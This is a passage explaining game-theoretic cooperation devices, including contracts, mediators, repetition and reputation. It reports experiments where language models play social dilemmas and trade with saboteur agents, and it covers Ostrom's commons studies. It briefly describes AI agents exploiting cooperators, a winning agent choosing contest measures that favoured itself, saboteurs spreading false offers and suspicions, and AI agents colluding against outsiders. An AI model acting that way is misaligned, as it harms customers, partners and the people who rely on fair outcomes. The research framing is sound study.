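| Device | Who must observe actions | Who enforces | What players must know beforehand | Does it solve the one-shot prisoner's dilemma? | Is mutual defection still an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
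| Play contract | The enforcer | A court or other authority | The terms, including what happens if someone refuses to sign | Yes | Yes, with nobody signing |
| Side payments | The enforcer | A court, or whoever holds the deposits | The promises, and roughly what cooperation costs and is worth to each player | Sometimes, depending on who may promise what | Yes if everyone must consent, but not always if each player can promise alone |
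| Advising mediator | Nobody | Nobody | How the mediator draws its advice | No | Yes, and it is the only one |
| Acting mediator | The mediator, who must see who delegates and sometimes what outsiders do | The mediator, by making the moves itself | The mediator's rule | Yes | Yes, unless the mediator can also promise payments |
| Repetition | The players | The players, by defecting later | The chance of another round | No, because it needs later rounds | Yes |

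The last entry for side payments depends on whether payments need everyone's agreement. If each player can promise payments alone, mutual defection is not an equilibrium under the standard payoffs, because either player would gain by paying the other to cooperate. If everyone must agree, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to refuse has no reason to accept.

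Devices that need less from outsiders generally need more from the players. A court, or a mediator that acts on the players' behalf, can make cooperation safe between strangers who will never meet again. Repetition needs no outsider, but it works only if the players are patient and can see enough of each other's moves. We cannot tell from theory alone which of these devices players will use most successfully.

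### Four dilemmas and six language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several devices using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as players. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The instructions told each model to maximize its own points. The models played four games:

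- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs were those of the standard table.
- **Public goods.** Three players each keep 1 or contribute it. Contributions grow by half, and all three share them equally. Everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both get that amount. Otherwise the player with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Both would like to name 5, but each gains by undercutting the other, and repeated undercutting leads to 2.
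- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the proceeds. Investing and sharing gives both 10. If the second player keeps everything, the payoffs are 0 and 20. The second player always gains by keeping, so the first does better not to invest, and both get 4.

In the repeated version, the models kept the same partner and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so δ was 0.8. The experimenters ran 15 rounds each time and gave later rounds less weight, which avoids the randomness of games that end by chance. Models could see the last three rounds. In two reputation versions, partners changed every round. In one, a model saw its partner's recent rounds. In the other, it also saw what earlier partners had done in their own games.

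For mediation and contracts, every model first proposed a design. All the players then voted for the designs they approved of, and the winning design took effect. The contracts were side payments that applied only if everyone accepted them, so no player could change the terms alone. This avoids the contest over promises that Jackson and Wilkie described.

### One theorem for all the devices

Tewolde and colleagues proved that if a game has a Nash equilibrium and a combination of actions that every player likes better, mediation or contracts can produce the better payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller reputation system can do the same if δ is high enough.

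The proof uses the same threat each time, which is to return to the original equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan:

- A mediator plays the better actions if everyone delegates. If anyone stays out, it plays the equilibrium actions for the rest.
- A contract lets each player who takes the better action collect a fixed sum from every other player. When everyone complies, the payments cancel out. On the standard table, a sum of 1.5 makes cooperation strictly dominant, since it pays 2 instead of 1.5 against a cooperator and 1.5 instead of 1 against a defector.
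- Repeated play uses the grim strategy.
- With changing partners, players mark as "bad" anyone who departs from the plan when all their partners are in good standing. They follow the plan only with partners who are also in good standing.

The last method requires a complete record that goes back through partners and their partners. If players see only their partner's own record, or only a few rounds of history, the theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium, but its threats may not be credible. The experiment used three-round histories, so its repetition and reputation versions had this weaker guarantee. The incentive to cooperate was still strong, because on the standard table a defector gains 1 but then loses at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95, over the next three rounds.

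The theorem is less general than the folk theorems because it covers only outcomes that are better for everyone than some equilibrium. The bad equilibrium also remains, as Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the models did

On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average results were:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
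|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a device, nearly all the cooperation came from GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in every game except public goods. The other models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step.

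The overall ranking doesn't show how much the results differed between games. Contracts did much better than mediation in the public-goods game but about equally well in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition came first in the trust game. But the trust-game score measures only how often the first player invested, not whether the second player shared, because the payoffs (0, 20) and (10, 10) have the same total.

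Averages can also hide exploitation. In the public-goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody contributed, while the Qwen model averaged 1.78, more than it would have had under full cooperation. Both figures varied widely between repeats.

### Why selection favored cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users switched to whichever models earned the most. The six models began with equal shares of the population, and the more successful ones gained share in each of 1,000 steps. By the end, the average payoff was 0.99 with repetition and 1.00 with mediation or contracts. Without a device, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02. They left out the reputation versions because changing partners made it impossible to calculate each pair's payoffs.

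Selection had opposite effects with and without the devices because they changed which behavior scored well. Without a device, the other models exploited GPT-4o whenever it cooperated, so it lost share and most of the remaining cooperation disappeared. With mediation, a model that failed to delegate missed the gains from cooperating. GPT-4o scored 0.24 on average, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored about 0.86. As the weaker models disappeared, the remaining ones met partners that used the device properly.

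This result depends on the starting population. On the standard table with δ = 0.8, the grim strategy earns more than constant defection only if more than a quarter of the other players also use it. A population with fewer conditional cooperators could move toward defection. The six models also never changed their behavior, so the simulation does not test whether someone could build a model to exploit the survivors.

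### Equal in theory, unequal in practice

The theorem shows that each device has a good equilibrium, but not how easily players will find it. Once everyone has accepted a well-designed contract, cooperation is dominant, so a player doesn't have to predict what the others will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, delegating to a good mediator is weakly dominant, which is nearly as simple. With repetition, cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner is likely to reciprocate, and when partners change, a player must also predict how strangers will interpret its record.

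The models' behavior mostly fits this explanation. Each vote needed only one good proposal, and most models could produce one. In the public-goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant. The models usually accepted winning contracts, but GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a good mediator. Failures to delegate matter more in larger groups. If each player independently delegates 80% of the time, two players will both delegate 64% of the time, but three will all delegate only 51% of the time.

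Reputation failed partly because the models handled records badly. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history, which removes much of the reward for a good record. They also did worse when they had more reason to care about the future, with the score in the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records falling from 0.54 at δ = 0.7 to 0.32 at δ = 0.9. The standard table may also have contributed to the failure, since it is on the borderline of Heller and Mohlin's conditions for lasting cooperation based on such records.

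A complicated device can also work less well than a simpler one when the problem is simple. In a stag hunt where hunting together has a payoff of 5, the models averaged 3.67 without a device, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with the simpler reputation records. Reputation was the best device here, although it was the weakest in the dilemmas.

The experiment ran each combination of models, game and device only three times, so the averages are more reliable than any single match. No game had more than three players or four actions, and developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones. The software also tracked every move and enforced every contract perfectly at no cost. The comparison therefore measures how well models use working devices, but leaves out the problems of observation and enforcement that often determine which device is available.

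### Later tests in richer settings

A marketplace experiment produced a different ranking. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, had 18 copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 barter three goods for 200 rounds. Each trader could make only one good, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 from each unit of the other two that it consumed. A trader could accept a swap and then keep both sides' goods. From round 51, the experimenters added saboteurs that always cheated, eventually 16 of them. The traders could always send messages, and each condition added one device. The average honest trader's total payoff was:

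| Device added to talk | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Freedom to choose trading partners | 1,352 |
| A regulator with rising fines | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| A court that charges filing fees | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 685 |

Contracts did badly because every trade needed a separate one. Traders proposed 4,817 contracts, rejected many or let them lapse, and breached 21% of those that came due. They completed only 2,717 trades with contracts available, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. A trader who would have delivered anyway gained little from the extra steps a contract required. Delegating a trade, by contrast, took a single action and cost nothing.

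In the condition without a device, traders met the same neighbors repeatedly and could see how each had behaved, so its good result is evidence for repetition as much as for talk. Mediation improved on that result by 29%.

These numbers come from one run per condition, so chance may explain some of the gaps. When Ng and Shen replaced the simple saboteurs with ones that could plan their attacks, the first version of the new saboteurs raised the honest traders' payoff under mediation by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that these saboteurs added useful trade, but chance variation between runs could also explain the increase. The payoff was only 7% lower with contracts than with talk alone. The most effective of six attacks reduced the payoff under mediation by 13%. It wasted traders' time with false offers and spread suspicions that nobody could check.

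Other studies suggest that contracts suit predictable settings best. In *CT-Bench*, the test in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), models bargain over resources they need to cross a board. Contracts worked better than ordinary trading, especially when the models could turn them into precise programs. That precision may be a drawback, though, when nobody can foresee every outcome. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), models negotiated mutually beneficial contracts when chance played little part. In one highly random environment, only three of nine pairs of models did so, and a simple negotiating rule did better than the models.

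Players who design their own device can also design it to favor themselves. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which competing agents settled a dispute by holding a performance tournament. The losers stood down as agreed, but the winner had chosen measures that favored itself.

### Talk and sanctions together

Real groups rarely rely on only one device. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested talk alone, sanctions alone and the two together. Their subjects shared a common-pool resource. It is hard to keep people out of such a resource, for example a fishery, and each user gets less from it as others take more.

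Eight subjects each divided tokens between a safe investment worth 5 cents per token and a shared pool. With X tokens in the pool, each token there earned 23 − X/4 cents. In equilibrium, each subject puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and each token in the pool earns 7 cents. The group would do best with 36 tokens in the pool, each earning 14 cents. The total gain over the safe investment would then be 36 × 9 = 324 cents, compared with 64 × 2 = 128 cents in equilibrium, so the equilibrium yields about 40% of the possible gain.

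Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, summarizes the results. When subjects had 25 tokens each, which made overuse especially tempting, the groups achieved these shares of the possible gain:

| | Before the cost of sanctions | After the cost |
|---|---|---|
| No talk or sanctions | −3% | |
| Talk before each round | 62% | |
| Sanctions only | 39% | No improvement left |
| One discussion, then sanctions | 85% | 69% |

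A subject could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another subject 10 to 80 cents. Theory predicts that nobody will do this in a game with a known end, because the punisher pays while everyone shares the benefit. Subjects often punished each other anyway. Most fines fell on people who overused the pool, but some subjects who had been fined took blind revenge on those who used it least.

Talk seems to make sanctions more useful by settling what counts as an offense. It also reduces the need for them, since subjects who promise to hold back mostly do. After subtracting the cost of the sanctions, however, the combined treatment was only 7 points ahead of repeated talk, so the evidence that sanctions add much is weaker than it looks from the 85%. A later study by Ostrom and others, in which people gathered tokens in a computerized environment, was reported under the headline *Communication trumps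 penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

In a further experiment, experienced subjects could decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four of six groups agreed on a plan and a system of fines. They achieved 93% of the possible gain, and only 4% of decisions broke the agreement. The two groups that did not agree achieved 56%, with a defection rate of 42%. Choosing the rules may have strengthened people's commitment to them, but the groups that agreed may also have been more cooperative to begin with.

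The AI traders also had both talk and sanctions, but they earned barely more than half as much as with talk alone. Ng and Shen attribute this to free riding, with each trader leaving punishment to the others. If nobody had punished anyone, though, the traders should have earned about as much as with talk alone, so the sanctions must have done damage, either directly or by discouraging trade.

### Formal contracts and informal agreements

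Economists call an agreement a relational contract if the parties keep it only because they value their future dealings. An employer's promise of a bonus for good judgment is an example, since a court can't easily measure judgment. Formal contracts can support such agreements or undermine them.

Contracts help repeated play when they reduce the gain from cheating. Suppose a court can make a lone defector on the standard table forfeit 0.5. This penalty is too small to deter defection in a single game, where the gain is 1. In a repeated game, however, it lowers the temptation payoff to 2.5, so the grim strategy requires a δ of at least 0.5/1.5, or 1/3, instead of 1/2.

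A small contract can sustain cooperation even when players know which round is the last. In Matsushima (2002), *Finitely Repeated Games with Small Side Payments*, players put money into a safe investment at the start, and the first to defect forfeits their deposit to the others. Suppose two players with the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9 each deposit 0.1, the deposits grow by 5% per round, and the game lasts 49 rounds. By the last round, each deposit is worth slightly more than 1, which is enough to deter defection. In earlier rounds, when the deposit is still small, the fear of losing later cooperation deters defection, so the players can cooperate throughout.

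Matsushima also proves that if the stage game has only one equilibrium, as the prisoner's dilemma does, a suitable contract can make efficient play the only subgame-perfect outcome. Combining a contract with repetition can therefore remove the mutual-defection equilibrium, which repetition alone never does. This requires a positive interest rate and enough rounds for the deposits to grow.

Formal contracts can do harm by giving people a better fallback if cooperation breaks down. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy showed in 1994 that a good enough formal contract can make every relational contract between an employer and a worker impossible, even one that would have been fully efficient. In the standard table with δ = 0.6, the grim strategy sustains cooperation and both players get 2. Suppose a court will now enforce a mediocre arrangement worth 1.6 to each player, which they can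 adopt if cooperation breaks down. A defector then gets 3 once and 1.6 afterward, for an average of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1.6 = 2.16. This is more than 2, so cooperation fails and the players end up with 1.6 each. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy also found cases where neither kind of contract is worthwhile alone but a combination is.

How the players bargain also affects what happens after a breakdown. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, Miller and Watson let two players negotiate and pay each other at the start of every round. If talks fail, no money changes hands and they play a default, which may be bad for both. Earlier theories of renegotiation in effect assumed that players would behave equally well whether or not they agreed.

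On the standard table, suppose that Row has defected and the default for the next round is that Row cooperates while Column defects. Both gain if they agree to cooperate instead, so Row pays Column to agree. The payment punishes Row without wasting anything. But if they have equal bargaining power and split the gain equally, Row's average falls only to 1.5, compared with 1 under the grim strategy. The possibility of a new agreement makes the threat more believable, but because the punishment is milder, cooperation requires δ to be at least 2/3 instead of 1/2.

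Miller and Watson assume that no court can enforce anything. Their argument suggests that if a court could, a formal contract that improves the default may weaken the informal agreement, even if the players never expect to use the contract.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

Efficiency in a game counts only the players' payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the devices they study could also help agents collude at other people's expense.

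The harm can be large. In Farrell and Maskin's example, two firms face a price equal to 2 minus their total output. If they form a cartel and cut that output from 4/3 to 1, the price rises from 2/3 to 1 and their joint profit rises from 8/9 to 1, a gain of about 0.11. Their customers' benefit, measured as the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, falls from 8/9 to 1/2. That is a loss of about 0.39, more than three times the firms' gain.

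A cartel can survive even when its price-fixing agreement is unenforceable, because it can rely on repeated play or on an intermediary that sets prices for several competitors. Authorities therefore have to undermine the other conditions for cooperation, for example by making it harder for rivals to monitor one another. The sugar refiners made monitoring easier when they banned secret discounts.

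Another approach is to watch the market for signs of collusion. *Guardrails Between Agents* mentions a proposal for a public regulator that imposes escalating penalties on colluding AI agents. Ng and Shen adapted this idea for the regulator in their marketplace, but it punished traders for cheating one another, so the experiment did not test whether it could stop them from colluding against their customers.

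Competition authorities use the same method as the prosecutor in Tucker's story. Many offer leniency to the first cartel member that confesses, which gives each firm a reason to betray the others. A binding promise to stay silent would make both suspects better off, but if they are guilty, the public has an interest in keeping them in a prisoner's dilemma.
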